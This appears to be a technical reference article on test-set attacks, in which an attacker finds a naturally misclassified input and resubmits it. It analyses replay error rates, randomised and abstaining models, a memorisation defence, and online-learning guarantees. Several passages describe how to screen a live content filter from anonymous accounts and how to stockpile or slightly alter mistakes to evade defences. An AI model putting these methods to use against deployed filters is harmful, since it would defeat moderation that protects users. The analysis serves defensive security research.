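# Test-set attacks on machine learning benchmarks and the replay of misclassified examples

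## What a test-set attack is

A test-set attack makes a machine learning model fail without altering any inputs. The attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong, then submits that example repeatedly. Researchers in machine learning security named the attack in 2018. It matters mainly because the usual measures of a model's reliability are valid only if nobody does this.

Suppose a website uses an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a photograph, to block pictures of weapons. Someone who wants weapons on the site uploads real, unedited photographs of guns, one after another. The classifier blocks the first 49 but lets through the fiftieth, which shows a rifle leaning against a fence in evening light. The uploader then posts that same photograph from every account they own. The classifier was right about 98% of the first 50 uploads, but it is wrong about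 every upload after that.

Searching for a mistake is *screening*, and submitting a known mistake again is *replay*. People sometimes do the screening for fun. "Not Hotdog" is a smartphone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, searched Twitter for users showing off its mistakes. Some of the pictures were jokes, such as a dachshund in a hot dog costume, but a granola bar and a traffic cone had fooled the app with little or no staging. These users presumably had no expertise in machine learning, and their only access to the model was the app on their phones.

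### What test error promises

*Test error*, written r, is the share of examples from the data distribution that a model gets wrong. The data distribution is the source of ordinary inputs. For the website, it consists of all the photographs that users would normally upload, each with its own probability of appearing. Nobody can check all of them, so developers keep back a *test set*, a sample with known correct answers that is not used in training, and count the model's mistakes on it.

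Forecasting future mistakes from that count depends on the *i.i.d. assumption*, short for "independent and identically distributed". *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) explains this as the condition that all training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. Here, that means tomorrow's photographs come from the same source as today's, and no photograph depends on earlier ones or on how the model classified them. If both conditions hold, a model that makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test photographs should make about 200 on the next 10,000, give or take a few dozen.

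Replay makes test error a poor predictor of how often a model will fail in use, even when the test error was measured correctly. The developers' figure of 2% was correct, and the rifle was always among the 2% of photographs that the classifier gets wrong. An honest user would come across that photograph about once in the lifetime of the site, but test error doesn't limit how often an attacker can submit it. A defender under attack needs to know the *replay error rate*, written r̃, which is the share of the attacker's submissions that the model gets wrong over the whole attack, including the search. It can approach 100% even when the model's test error is tiny.

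Replay also needs a model that gives the same answer when an input is repeated. Most deployed models do, because developers freeze them after training and run the frozen versions indefinitely. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, explains that developers do this because further training can ruin a working model, whereas they can examine a frozen one carefully before releasing it. A *fixed model* uses the same rule for turning inputs into outputs throughout deployment, though the rule may contain a random element. A *changing model* behaves differently depending on the inputs it has already received. Either kind may also have the option of *abstention*, which means declining to classify an input.

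### The vocabulary of attacks

A *threat model* describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, the claim that a model is "robust" has no definite meaning.

The main distinction among attackers' goals is between *untargeted* attacks, where any wrong answer will do, and *targeted* attacks, where the attacker needs one specific wrong answer. For example, an intruder at a door with face recognition needs a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake them for someone with permission to enter. Test-set attacks suit the untargeted case better, since an attacker who alters nothing has to rely on whatever mistakes the model happens to make.

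A *black-box* attacker sees only the model's outputs, and a *white-box* attacker has the full model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, places "gray-box" cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters. Usage varies, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) separates black-box attackers who may probe the model from those who may not. An attacker who cannot probe the live system cannot use it to screen examples, and so needs examples that fool most models.

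In a test-set attack, the attacker's knowledge of the model mostly determines where the screening happens, and so how risky it is. Goodfellow's agenda gives the example of a guarded checkpoint with face recognition, where intruders wear glasses with patterns designed to fool the system. An intruder who keeps coming back in different glasses is likely to be arrested, so screening at the checkpoint is a poor plan. But if the system is a commercial product, intruders can buy one, test the glasses at home, and go to the checkpoint once. By contrast, an attacker can screen against a live detector of faked images without risk, by uploading candidate fakes from a series of anonymous accounts and watching which ones it flags. If many different images would do the same political damage, it also matters little which one gets through.

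A *perturbation* is an often very small change to an existing input, and the *starting point* is the natural example the attacker changes. Most research on perturbations has studied a game in which the attacker receives a random starting point and may change it only within a fixed limit. *Robust accuracy* is the model's accuracy in that game when every perturbation is as harmful as the rules allow. Because the starting point is random, robust accuracy does not measure replay.

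The meaning of *adversarial example* is contested. Goodfellow coined the term while helping to write a 2013 paper on image classifiers, where it meant a photograph with an imperceptible, carefully computed alteration. He now prefers a broader definition from a 2017 blog post he wrote with colleagues at OpenAI, which covers any input that an attacker intends the model to get wrong. His example is a phone snapshot of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". He had altered nothing, but he counts the photo as adversarial because he had looked for a setting that would fool the model. He adds that the attempt need not succeed. If it had to, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and measuring it would reveal nothing.

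Gilmer and colleagues adopt the broad definition because they consider who supplied the input to be what matters. That definition is sensible for this subject, but it has not become standard. Kurakin and colleagues reserve the term for an example that an adversary has modified, and the glossary of Vassilev and colleagues likewise uses the phrase "a modified testing sample". By that wording, the rifle photograph is not an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues also require modified inputs for *evasion*, the class of attack that changes a deployed model's predictions, so a replayed ordinary photograph has no obvious place in the closest thing the field has to an official vocabulary.

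### From one slide to a research agenda

The term "test set attack" appears on a slide from a keynote that Goodfellow, then at Google Brain, gave at a deep learning security workshop in San Francisco. The workshop took place on 24 May 2018, according to the slides of another keynote there, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* Under the heading "Security Requires Moving Beyond I.I.D.", Goodfellow listed two ways for an attacker to break the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. The attacker can send unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so that the inputs are no longer identically distributed. The attacker can also find one input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, which violates independence. Goodfellow labelled this second method "test set attack" in brackets.

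This classification is slightly too simple. Replay breaks both halves of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed, because the five-hundredth submission is far more likely than the first to be an input the model misclassifies, so the two do not share a distribution. The label is right that every input is genuine, which means a defence that hardens a model against strange-looking inputs has none to act on.

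Repetition was thus part of the idea from the start, though it got one line in a talk mostly about perturbations. In July, a paper by Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, used the attack for a different purpose. It examined well over fifty papers that proposed defences against small perturbations and, in the view of Gilmer and colleagues, addressed no actual security problem. They used the test-set attack to check whether an adversary could do well under a paper's own rules without perturbing anything. The adversary could hope that the random starting point was one the model already got wrong, or feed in test examples until an error appeared. Every defence they surveyed was open to this, since every one reported a test error above zero. Many of the defences had also raised the test error, which made the defended model more vulnerable to the attack than the undefended one.

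That description stops at the first error, as does the one in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018). The paper calls the method "simple guess-and-check" and lists it among the ways a model with good expected performance can still fail badly in the worst case.

Goodfellow had already disagreed with his co-authors in the July paper. They held that a model that errs over a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He replied, in a subsection of his own, that the volume mostly doesn't matter and that security depends on things like how easy the errors are to find and how repeatable they are. His agenda of March 2019 builds on this. It describes an attacker who presents test examples until the model makes a mistake and then repeats that mistake indefinitely. He credits the attack to Gilmer and colleagues, despite his own earlier slide on it,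 but disagrees with them about the remedy. They want to reduce the number of errors, but he argues that this is no defence while a single error remains, and that the model itself has to keep changing. The agenda contains no experiments, and he describes its attacks and defences as "hello world" examples, programmers' slang for the simplest working demonstration.

The two emphases lead to different advice, and which is better depends on how much one of the model's mistakes is worth to the attacker. If the attacker needs to succeed only once, for example to get a single malicious file past a scanner, replay adds nothing. Halving the test error then doubles the expected length of the search, which is a real gain for the defender if each failed attempt carries a risk for the attacker. A spammer, however, earns money from every message that gets through. The spammer needs to search only once,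 at the beginning, so halving the test error just postpones the moment when everything gets through. But replay works only if the model gives the same answer twice and no defender notices that the same input keeps arriving.

### Four attackers

The table sorts attackers by what each one may choose. Its last column assumes a fixed model with no random element.

| Attacker | Chooses the example? | Alters it? | Repeats it? | Share of wrong answers |
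|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only samples from the data distribution | No | No | No | The test error |
| Perturbs a random starting point | No | Yes, within limits | No | 100% minus the robust accuracy |
| Screens live and replays | By trial and error | No | Yes | The test error during the search, then 100% |
| Holds labelled examples and a copy of the model | Yes, in advance | No | Yes | 100% from the first submission |

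An attacker who only samples inputs behaves like an ordinary user, and is the only opponent for whom test error is the right measure. Most of the defence literature is about attackers who perturb a random starting point, which takes some technical skill. Live screening takes patience and the ability to recognise a wrong answer, which a person can usually do for photographs by looking at them.

An attacker with a private copy of the model needs labelled examples because the copy gives only answers, and the labels show which answers are wrong. Such examples are often easy to get. Gilmer and colleagues observe that most papers on perturbation defences already assume the attacker has the training and test data, so it would be odd to forbid the attacker from using them unmodified. This attacker can also collect many different mistakes and never send the same one twice.

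Real attackers can combine these abilities. Goodfellow points out that someone who tests a model with perturbed examples will find a first mistake sooner than someone who uses natural ones. The plain test-set attack is about the minimum a defender should expect from anyone who can choose the model's inputs.

### What the name does not cover

In a test-set attack, the attacker resends an input that a finished model has already misclassified. The name is slightly misleading, because the attack doesn't harm a test set and the attacker doesn't need to have one. The attack changes neither the model nor its score, unlike training on test data, which developers do by accident or to cheat, and which inflates the score. It also differs from *poisoning*, which interferes with a model during training, for instance by planting malicious examples in its data. In a network replay attack, an eavesdropper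 captures a valid message, such as a login, and sends it again, so the receiver was right to accept it the first time, whereas a test-set attacker resends a input the model originally got wrong. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes a different attack, in which a contestant uses the reported accuracy of each submission to guess a benchmark's hidden labels and raise a score.

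## The arithmetic of repeating one mistake

The damage from replay depends mainly on the model's test error, r, and on m, the number of submissions the attacker can make before someone replaces the model or locks the attacker out. In his 2019 agenda, Goodfellow works out what a test-set attack does to each common kind of defence. Most of his reasoning is sound. One of his figures is too favourable to the defender by a factor of about ten, but correcting it strengthens his argument.

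### A fixed model with no random element

The simplest case is a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. If the model gets each fresh example wrong with probability r, finding the first mistake takes 1/r tries on average. Goodfellow's example uses CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small photographs in ten classes with a test set of 10,000. If r is 0.02 and the attacker can make 10,000 submissions, the search takes 50 tries on average. The attacker then uses the remaining 9,950 submissions to repeat the mistake. Including the first mistake, the model gives 9,951 wrong answers, an error rate of 99.51%.

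His general formula is

r̃ = (m − 1/r) / m

This leaves out the first mistake and so gives 99.50%, but the difference is trivial. For any r above zero, r̃ approaches 100% as m grows.

Defences against perturbations don't help. *Adversarial training* means training a model on perturbed examples, and a *certified defence* comes with a proof that no perturbation within a set limit can change the model's answer. Both produce a fixed model that still makes some mistakes on natural examples, often more than an undefended model makes. Suppose adversarial training raises r from 2% to 13%. The search then takes about 8 tries instead of 50, and r̃ rises from 99.51% to 99.93%.

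One defense is to make r very small. To hold r̃ to 5% over 10,000 submissions, Goodfellow's formula requires the search to last 9,500 tries, so r must be roughly 10⁻⁴, or one mistake in 10,000. He doubts that this is possible for many tasks, because some inputs are ambiguous and even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes. Its error rate is called the *Bayes error rate*. He knows of no good way to estimate it for CIFAR-10, but he thinks it is reasonable to believe that it is well above 10⁻⁴ for many tasks.

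An image's ambiguity doesn't excuse a classifier's error when there is an attacker. A photograph of a realistic toy pistol can look exactly like one of a real pistol. Whichever answer a weapon filter gives, it will be wrong about one of them, and the person uploading the picture knows which one they have.

### Why 10⁻⁴ is not low enough

At r = 10⁻⁴ and m = 10,000, the formula gives an error rate of exactly zero. At r = 10⁻⁵ it gives minus 900%, which is impossible. The formula is wrong because it treats every search as if it took the average time, when search times vary a great deal. With r = 10⁻⁴, about one attacker in ten finds a mistake within the first 1,000 tries and gets more than 9,000 wrong answers by repeating it. An attacker who would need 30,000 tries runs out of submissions before finding a mistake. That attacker gets zero wrong answers, but the formula counts minus 20,000, which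 cancels out the gains of attackers who find a mistake early.

Goodfellow doesn't give the exact average, and the derivation here is this reference's own calculation. Submission number t gets a wrong answer if the attacker has come across a mistake by then, either on that try or on an earlier one. The chance of seeing no mistake in t independent tries is (1−r)^t, so submission t is wrong with probability 1 − (1−r)^t. Averaging this over all the submissions from 1 to m gives

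r̃ = 1 − (1−r)(1 − (1−r)^m) / (rm)

The table compares the two formulas for 10,000 submissions.

| Test error r | Average search (1/r) | r̃ by the simple formula | r̃ exactly | Deployments in which the attacker finds no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 99.50% | 99.51% | Practically none |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% | About 1 in 22,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0% | 37% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | −900% | 4.8% | 90% |

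The formulas agree as long as the average search is much shorter than the deployment. They diverge around r = 10⁻⁴, the value used in the 5% claim. At that value the true average is about 37%, and r would have to fall to just above 10⁻⁵ to bring it down to 5%. If the Bayes error rate for a task rules out 10⁻⁴, it also rules out 10⁻⁵.

The 5% average is also misleading, because almost no such deployment has an error rate near 5%. In about 90% of them, the attacker never finds a mistake and the replay error rate is zero. In the other 10%, the attacker finds one at a roughly random time and repeats it until the end, so the model gets about half of all submissions wrong on average. A company that runs thousands of separate models might reasonably plan for the 5% average, but someone who runs one model has a one in ten chance of a much higher error rate.

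When r is small, r̃ depends almost entirely on the product of r and m, so a tenfold increase in submissions cancels a tenfold improvement in the model. A model with r = 10⁻⁵ performs well across 10,000 submissions, but across a million its average error rate is 90%. A defender who can't improve the model can get the same benefit by allowing fewer submissions. Goodfellow suggests limiting how often each user can query the model, since many honest users need only a few queries and the attacker needs about 1/r. The limit has to apply to the attacker as a whole, because someone with fifty accounts can make fifty tries with one query each.

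These figures assume that the attacker draws natural examples at random. An attacker who alters the examples can search much faster. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across images of handwritten digits, and needed a median of 6 queries to find an error in a model that nobody had yet broken within the usual perturbation limits. Sampling natural examples would be that quick only if the test error were about 11%. They also describe an earlier result on an artificial dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors even though the model's test error was below 10⁻⁸. Random sampling would have taken more than 100 million tries on average. That result may not carry over to photographs, but it is a reason to treat 1/r as the search time of an attacker who only samples natural examples.

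### Working through a finite test set

An attacker who has a benchmark's test set can go through it in random order, without repeating any example, until the model misclassifies one. This is closer to Goodfellow's set-up, in which the adversary presents a test set of m examples, and the arithmetic is slightly different.

If the set has N examples and the model gets K of them wrong, the first mistake comes at position (N+1)/(K+1) on average. The reason is that the K mistakes divide the correctly classified examples into K+1 stretches, all of the same average length, and the attacker only has to get through the first one. With 200 mistakes in 10,000, that is 10,001/201, or about position 50, the same as before. If the attacker may make N submissions in all, the average replay error rate is

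r̃ = K/(K+1) × (N+1)/N

For any large test set, this is approximately K/(K+1). A model with 200 mistakes gets 99.5% of the submissions wrong, one with four mistakes gets 80% wrong, and one with a single mistake in 10,000 still gets half wrong, so no model with even one mistake on the list can keep the average to 5%. The 50% figure is higher than the 37% for r = 10⁻⁴ because an attacker who draws from the data distribution may never find a mistake, while one who works through the list eventually will.

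### How large a test would have to be

A perfect score on 10,000 examples protects against an attacker who has only those examples. If the attacker can find others, the risk depends on how high r might still be.

Medical statisticians have the same problem when a small trial of a new treatment shows no side effects. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact answer. If the true rate is u, the chance of seeing no events in n independent cases is (1−u)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which that chance is 5%:

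u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that causes permanent hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a protective treatment alongside it and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident only that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a small trial found no harm.

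For a classifier with a perfect score on 10,000 examples, the bound on its error rate is about 3 × 10⁻⁴. A model with that error rate would get about 68% of an attacker's 10,000 submissions wrong, on average. Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁵ requires a perfect score on about 300,000 correctly labeled examples.

The attacker's search is, in effect, more testing. Suppose that before the test every value of r seemed equally likely. After 10,000 clean results, there is still about an even chance that the next 10,000 examples contain a mistake. If the attacker submits them, the expected replay error rate is 31%. To be fairly safe, the developers have to test many more examples than the attacker will try.

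If the test turns up an error, it has to be even larger. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for certifying a failure rate of at most 5%, at 90% confidence, for a policy trained by trial and error in a simulated task. This takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The same method, applied to a target of 10⁻⁵ at 95% confidence, needs roughly 474,000 examples if the model makes one mistake. The developers also now know of an input that an attacker could replay as long as the model stays unchanged. They can patch the error, but that produces a different model, which the test did not cover.

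Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reaches a similar limit by asking how far a clean result should change someone's mind. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is p and that it is half of p. If p is 1%, 138 clean trials double the odds in favour of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to 1/p, so with at most 100,000 trials, a clean result can't double the odds once p is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. To hold replay to 5%, a fixed model needs an error rate slightly below that value.

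Kaur also distinguishes how often a model fails from whether it can fail at all. One reproducible failure is strong evidence that it can, whereas any number of trials without a failure is almost no evidence that it can't. Replaying a misclassified example against a fixed model depends much more on whether the model can fail than on how often it does.

Methods that reduce the amount of testing needed don't fit this problem well. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by sampling alone would take three billion error-free runs. Its alternative is to prove mathematically that a program is right on most inputs and to sample only the rest. If a proof covered all but 1% of a classifier's inputs, 3,000 error-free tests on the remaining 1% would be enough for a target failure rate of 10⁻⁵. But a proof needs an exact definition of the right answer,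 and nobody has one for whether a photograph shows a gun.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors (2025)* estimates how likely each query in a test set is to produce an unwanted behaviour, then extrapolates from the riskiest queries to deployments far too large to test. The forecast depends on future queries resembling those in the test set. That might be true while an attacker is still searching, so the method could help predict when the first mistake will turn up. It stops being true once the attacker starts replaying that mistake, because every query is then the same.

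### Models that answer at random

A fixed model can also answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input but never change. Each input x then has its own error rate, which Goodfellow writes as r_x, and an attacker who keeps repeating one input gets r̃ = r_x in the long run.

Randomness helps the defender only a little. If the most likely label for an input is wrong, the correct label is no more likely than that one, so its probability is at most a half and the model is wrong about that input at least half the time. Unless its most likely label is right for every input, a random model can reduce r̃ only to about 50%. Even to achieve that, the developers would have to make the model choose randomly between labels on a great many inputs that it now gets right, because they don't know where the mistakes are.

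The exception is a model whose errors come only from randomness. Suppose a model labels every photograph correctly with probability 98%, independently each time. Its test error and replay error rates are both 2%, because it is equally likely to get any photograph wrong. But its developer could remove almost all of these errors by running the model a hundred times on each photograph and taking the majority answer. Randomness therefore protects against replay only when the model would make almost no errors without it.

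An attacker who needs to succeed only once will usually prefer a randomized model. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied an attacker who submits the same input repeatedly, hoping for one wrong answer. They call the effect the "Nag Factor", after research on children who keep asking for something until their parents give in. If the model is right about an input with probability p on each try, the chance that it is right N times in a row is p^N. When p is 98%, the attacker has a 64% chance of at least one success within 50 tries.

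They measured this on *randomised smoothing*, a well-known defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on the classifier's answers. They ran 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test picture through a classifier, grouped the answers into votes, and worked out how often each picture's vote would go wrong. Then they compared this with a version that adds the same noise every time and so always gives the same answer. As the attacker got more tries, the random version's accuracy fell while the other's stayed flat. This was true even with 100 copies per vote, the number the defence's inventors used.

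Lucas and colleagues conclude that a random model is always more vulnerable to a persistent attacker than a fixed version of itself. This is right on average for an attacker who wants one particular input to get through, but not for one who wants a high error rate over the whole deployment. If the developers of the imaginary 98% model freeze its randomness, 2% of photographs become permanent mistakes, and an attacker who can send any photograph, such as a spammer, will find one and push r̃ above 99% by resubmitting it. If they leave the model random, r̃ stays at 2%, but someone who wants one particular photograph to get through can keep submitting it until it does.

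Randomness also makes the search harder. The first wrong answer may have been a fluke, so the attacker has to keep an estimate of r_x for each input and decide when to stop looking for a better input. *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions* (Jamieson, Haas and Recht, 2016) analyses nearly the same problem using a bag of biased coins. A small share α of the coins come up heads more often than the rest. The player wants to find one of these in as few flips as possible, and must choose between flipping the same coin again and drawing a new one. For the attacker, a coin is an image, a flip is a submission, and heads is a wrong answer.

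Any reliable method needs a number of flips at least proportional to 1/α, which corresponds to the 1/r of the simpler attack. If the two kinds of coin are hard to tell apart, the number also grows with the inverse square of the difference between their biases. Flipping every coin equally often can then waste many flips, so a good player drops unpromising coins early. Jamieson and colleagues also found near-optimal methods that work without knowing α or the two biases in advance, as a black-box attacker would have to.

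In practice the attacker may need few extra submissions. Suppose that a model is wrong 60% of the time on one image in fifty and 1% of the time on the rest. An attacker who submits each new image once will go through about 83 images on average before the model gets one of the error-prone images wrong. The model will also get about one of the other images wrong along the way, but a few repeats will expose this false alarm. The whole search might take 100 submissions out of 10,000, and the attacker can use the rest to repeat an image that the model gets wrong 60% of the time.

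### Models that may decline to answer

If the model can abstain, r is best defined as the share of all inputs that it answers wrongly, so abstentions don't count as errors. A model that declines to answer when it is unsure will presumably have a lower r, but the formulas stay the same. If abstention cuts r from 2% to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 tries instead of 50 to find a mistake, and the replay error rate over 10,000 submissions is still 90%.

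Goodfellow says that abstaining at random doesn't change the analysis much either. But random abstention does remove the 50% floor. A model might give some image a wrong label 40% of the time, the right label 30% of the time, and no answer the other 30%. Replay then succeeds only 40% of the time, even though the wrong label is the most likely output. The defender can lower that figure by abstaining more, but then more honest users get no answer.

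### The memorisation defence

A model that changes between submissions can stop an attacker from using the same mistake twice, which no fixed model can do. In Goodfellow's *memorisation defence*, the model records every input it sees and abstains when one is repeated. Fresh examples produce an error rate of r on average and repeated ones produce abstentions, so the expected r̃ is at most r. With r = 0.02 and 10,000 submissions, an attacker who submits only fresh examples gets about 200 wrong answers, while an attacker who keeps replaying the first mistake gets only one.

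The defence also affects honest users, because they repeat inputs too. If someone sends the same e-mail to two people whose mail programs both query a central spam filter, the filter abstains on the second copy. An ordinary benchmark would usually not reveal this problem, since almost all its examples are different. The defence also makes a new attack possible. A malicious user can submit a popular newsletter to the filter before its real readers do, and the filter will then abstain on every copy they receive. The effect depends on how abstentions are handled. Goodfellow suggests that a spam filter could treat every abstention as spam, which would stop the attacker's messages but also block the newsletter.

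An attacker can change a few pixels of a previously misclassified input so that it looks new, and the defender can respond by rejecting near-duplicates as well. Goodfellow leaves open which side would win, and settling that would take experiments on real memory-based defences. He also points out that a model can recognise a repeated input without having its correct label. He proposes *active learning*, in which the model sends suspicious inputs to people for labelling, so that it could then answer a repeated input correctly instead of refusing it.

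### When the attacker needs a specific wrong answer

Targeted attacks take longer because only mistakes that produce the attacker's chosen class are useful. In the formulas, r becomes the share of inputs misclassified as that class. Goodfellow roughly estimates this share by dividing the ordinary test error by k, the number of classes. For CIFAR-10, with ten classes and a test error of 0.02, this gives r = 0.002. The search then takes 500 tries on average, and r̃ over 10,000 submissions is about 95%. With 1,000 classes and the same test error, the search takes 50,000 tries on average and r̃ falls to about 9%. A speech recogniser outputs whole sentences, so k is astronomically large, and an attacker has almost no chance of finding an ordinary recording that it mishears as one particular sentence.

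Dividing by k assumes that mistakes are spread evenly over the classes, which they rarely are. An image classifier is much more likely to mistake a cat for a dog than for a lorry. An attacker will therefore find a common confusion sooner than the estimate suggests, but may never find a rare one.

Randomness is a better defence against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. Even if the attacker's chosen label is the most likely one for some input, its probability could still be as low as 1/k, compared with the 50% floor for untargeted attacks. The memorisation defence also no longer needs abstention, because the model can answer a repeated input with a label chosen uniformly at random, which matches the attacker's target only once in k times. This would fail against an untargeted attacker, who could submit any image twice, even one the model classifies perfectly, and with ten classes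 the second answer would be wrong 90% of the time.

### The attacker who stockpiles mistakes

A white-box attacker can test inputs on a private copy of the model, then begin the live attack with a known mistake. If the model is fixed but its outputs are random, the attacker can take as long as necessary to find the input with the highest error rate and begin with that.

The memorisation defence fails against this attacker. It stops anyone from using a mistake twice, so the attacker collects m different mistakes beforehand and submits each once. The model has not memorised any of them, so it gets every one wrong. Goodfellow concludes that this attacker does even better than a black-box attacker could in the long run.

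He doesn't say how many labelled examples the stockpile requires, and it may be a lot. Collecting m different mistakes takes about m/r examples. For 10,000 mistakes at r = 0.02, that is 500,000 photographs, fifty times as many as the CIFAR-10 test set contains. Someone with only the test set would have about 200 mistakes, and once those ran out, would be no better off than an attacker who had searched live. Altering the images reduces the number of photographs needed. If slightly changed copies of one mistake are also mistakes, and the memory catches only exact repeats, a single photograph can supply as many mistakes as the attacker wants.

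Because the attacker needs m/r examples against a model with a memory, a low test error also protects that model more than it protects one without a memory. Halving r doubles the number of examples the attacker has to find for every wrong answer from a model that remembers, but only delays replay against a fixed model. Goodfellow suspects that defences in general work like this, and that adding one component may bring no measurable benefit until the others are in place.

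The stockpile works because the memorisation defence leaves the model's response to every new input exactly as it was when the attacker copied the model. Goodfellow hopes for a defence in which the whole model keeps changing in ways the attacker can't predict, so that a copy goes out of date and the mistakes collected from it stop working. He calls this setting "white fading to black box", but he had no such defence in 2019.

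## Learning guarantees when an adversary picks the test examples

In 2019, Goodfellow called for models that keep changing. Learning theorists had by then spent three decades studying models that change after every answer, and had proved limits on how often such a model can fail when an opponent chooses its inputs. The proofs usually assume the model gets help that a deployed classifier lacks, most often the correct label after each answer.

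### Learning from each mistake

In *online learning*, training and testing happen together. In each round, the learner receives an input, predicts its label, and then receives the correct label. A *mistake bound* is a limit on the total number of wrong predictions over any sequence of inputs, including one that an attacker chooses by watching the learner.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, and the correct rule is to block everything from 0.30 upwards. Two models start out blocking everything from 0.40 upwards. One stays fixed, and the other is updated with the correct answer after each round. An attacker tries 0.80, then 0.35, and repeats any input that a model wrongly allows.

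| Round | Input | Correct answer | Fixed model | Model that hears the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | Block | Block | Block |
| 2 | 0.35 | Block | Allow (wrong) | Allow (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.35 | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| 4 | 0.35 | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |
| 5 | 0.35 | Block | Allow (wrong) | Block |

The fixed model is wrong four times out of five, and will be wrong in every later round. The other model lowers its cutoff to 0.35 after round 2 and never gets that input wrong again. If it weren't given the correct answer, its cutoff would not change, and the last two columns would be identical.

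The attacker can still look for a new example that the learner misclassifies, such as 0.32. If there are only 1,000 possible cutoffs, the learner can choose the label that most of the remaining cutoffs would produce. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the learner makes at most nine mistakes, however long the attack lasts. Over 10,000 submissions, the replay error rate is at most 0.09%.

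If the cutoff can be any real number, no such limit exists, because the attacker can always submit a number from the gap that is still in doubt, and the gap never closes. The general measure of how many mistakes an attacker can force is the *Littlestone dimension*, named after Nick Littlestone, who did the original work in 1987. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) summarises it. The dimension is the largest number of rounds for which an attacker can choose each input based on the learner's earlier answers and declare every answer wrong, with some rule in the class fitting all the declared labels whatever the learner answers. An attacker can force any learner to make roughly that many mistakes, and the best learner makes roughly no more. The dimension is infinite for cutoffs on the real line.

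The corresponding measure for i.i.d. examples is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis and written d. A class of rules *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them, some rule in the class produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Cutoffs have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff blocks the lower of two numbers and allows the higher. A class can therefore be very easy to learn from random examples but impossible to learn from examples an attacker picks. Most later work seeks guarantees that depend on d even though an attacker picks some or all of the inputs.

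### A batch full of copies

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the replay problem. A classifier that must always answer can't avoid this problem, so the paper's learner may abstain. The learner also sees the whole batch of unlabeled test examples before deciding which ones to answer.

The learner first trains an ordinary classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the algorithm, then takes n fresh ordinary examples and replaces as many as they like with anything at all. The guarantee limits two quantities:

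- the share of the attacker's batch that the learner answers wrongly;
- the share of the original, ordinary examples on which it would abstain.

Abstentions on the attacker's own examples don't count, because abstaining on nearly all of them may be the right thing to do.

The algorithm, *Rejectron*, looks for another rule in the same class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the batch. Wherever the two disagree, the training data don't determine the answer, so the learner abstains. It repeats this until it can find no such rule. Few errors then remain, because the correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data. If h were still wrong on more than ε of the batch, the correct rule would meet the search criteria, so the search would not have stopped.

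Each pass removes more than ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes. The learner also never abstains on a training example, and a standard argument from VC dimension then implies that it rarely abstains on other ordinary examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, both quantities are at most

ε* = √((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

whatever the attacker puts in the batch.

Suppose the batch consists entirely of copies of one photograph that h gets wrong. The error rate would be 100%, so the algorithm can't stop until it abstains on that photograph. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, ε* is about 6%, so the attacker can cause at most about 6,000 errors instead of 100,000. Using several misclassified photographs doesn't help the attacker, because the limit applies to all the errors together. The learner can aim for an error rate of 1%, but on the same data the limit on abstentions then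 rises to about 35%.

Rejectron also handles an attacker who floods the batch with copies of a popular newsletter better than the memorisation defence does. If the training data determine how to classify the newsletter, no rival rule disagrees about it, so the learner keeps classifying it. Repetition can make Rejectron abstain only when the training data leave the correct label in doubt.

The guarantee requires many examples. When training and test examples come from the same distribution, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can in general beat a rate of √(d/n) against arbitrary test examples, so reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples, both in the labelled training set and in the unlabelled batch.

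Noise is a more serious problem. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule in the class has an error rate of up to η, no learner can guarantee that both quantities are below √(η/8), which is 5% for η = 2%. In their noisy model, they also assume that the best rule does equally well on the attacker's examples. An attacker can easily violate this assumption by filling the batch with copies of a photograph that every rule in the class gets wrong.

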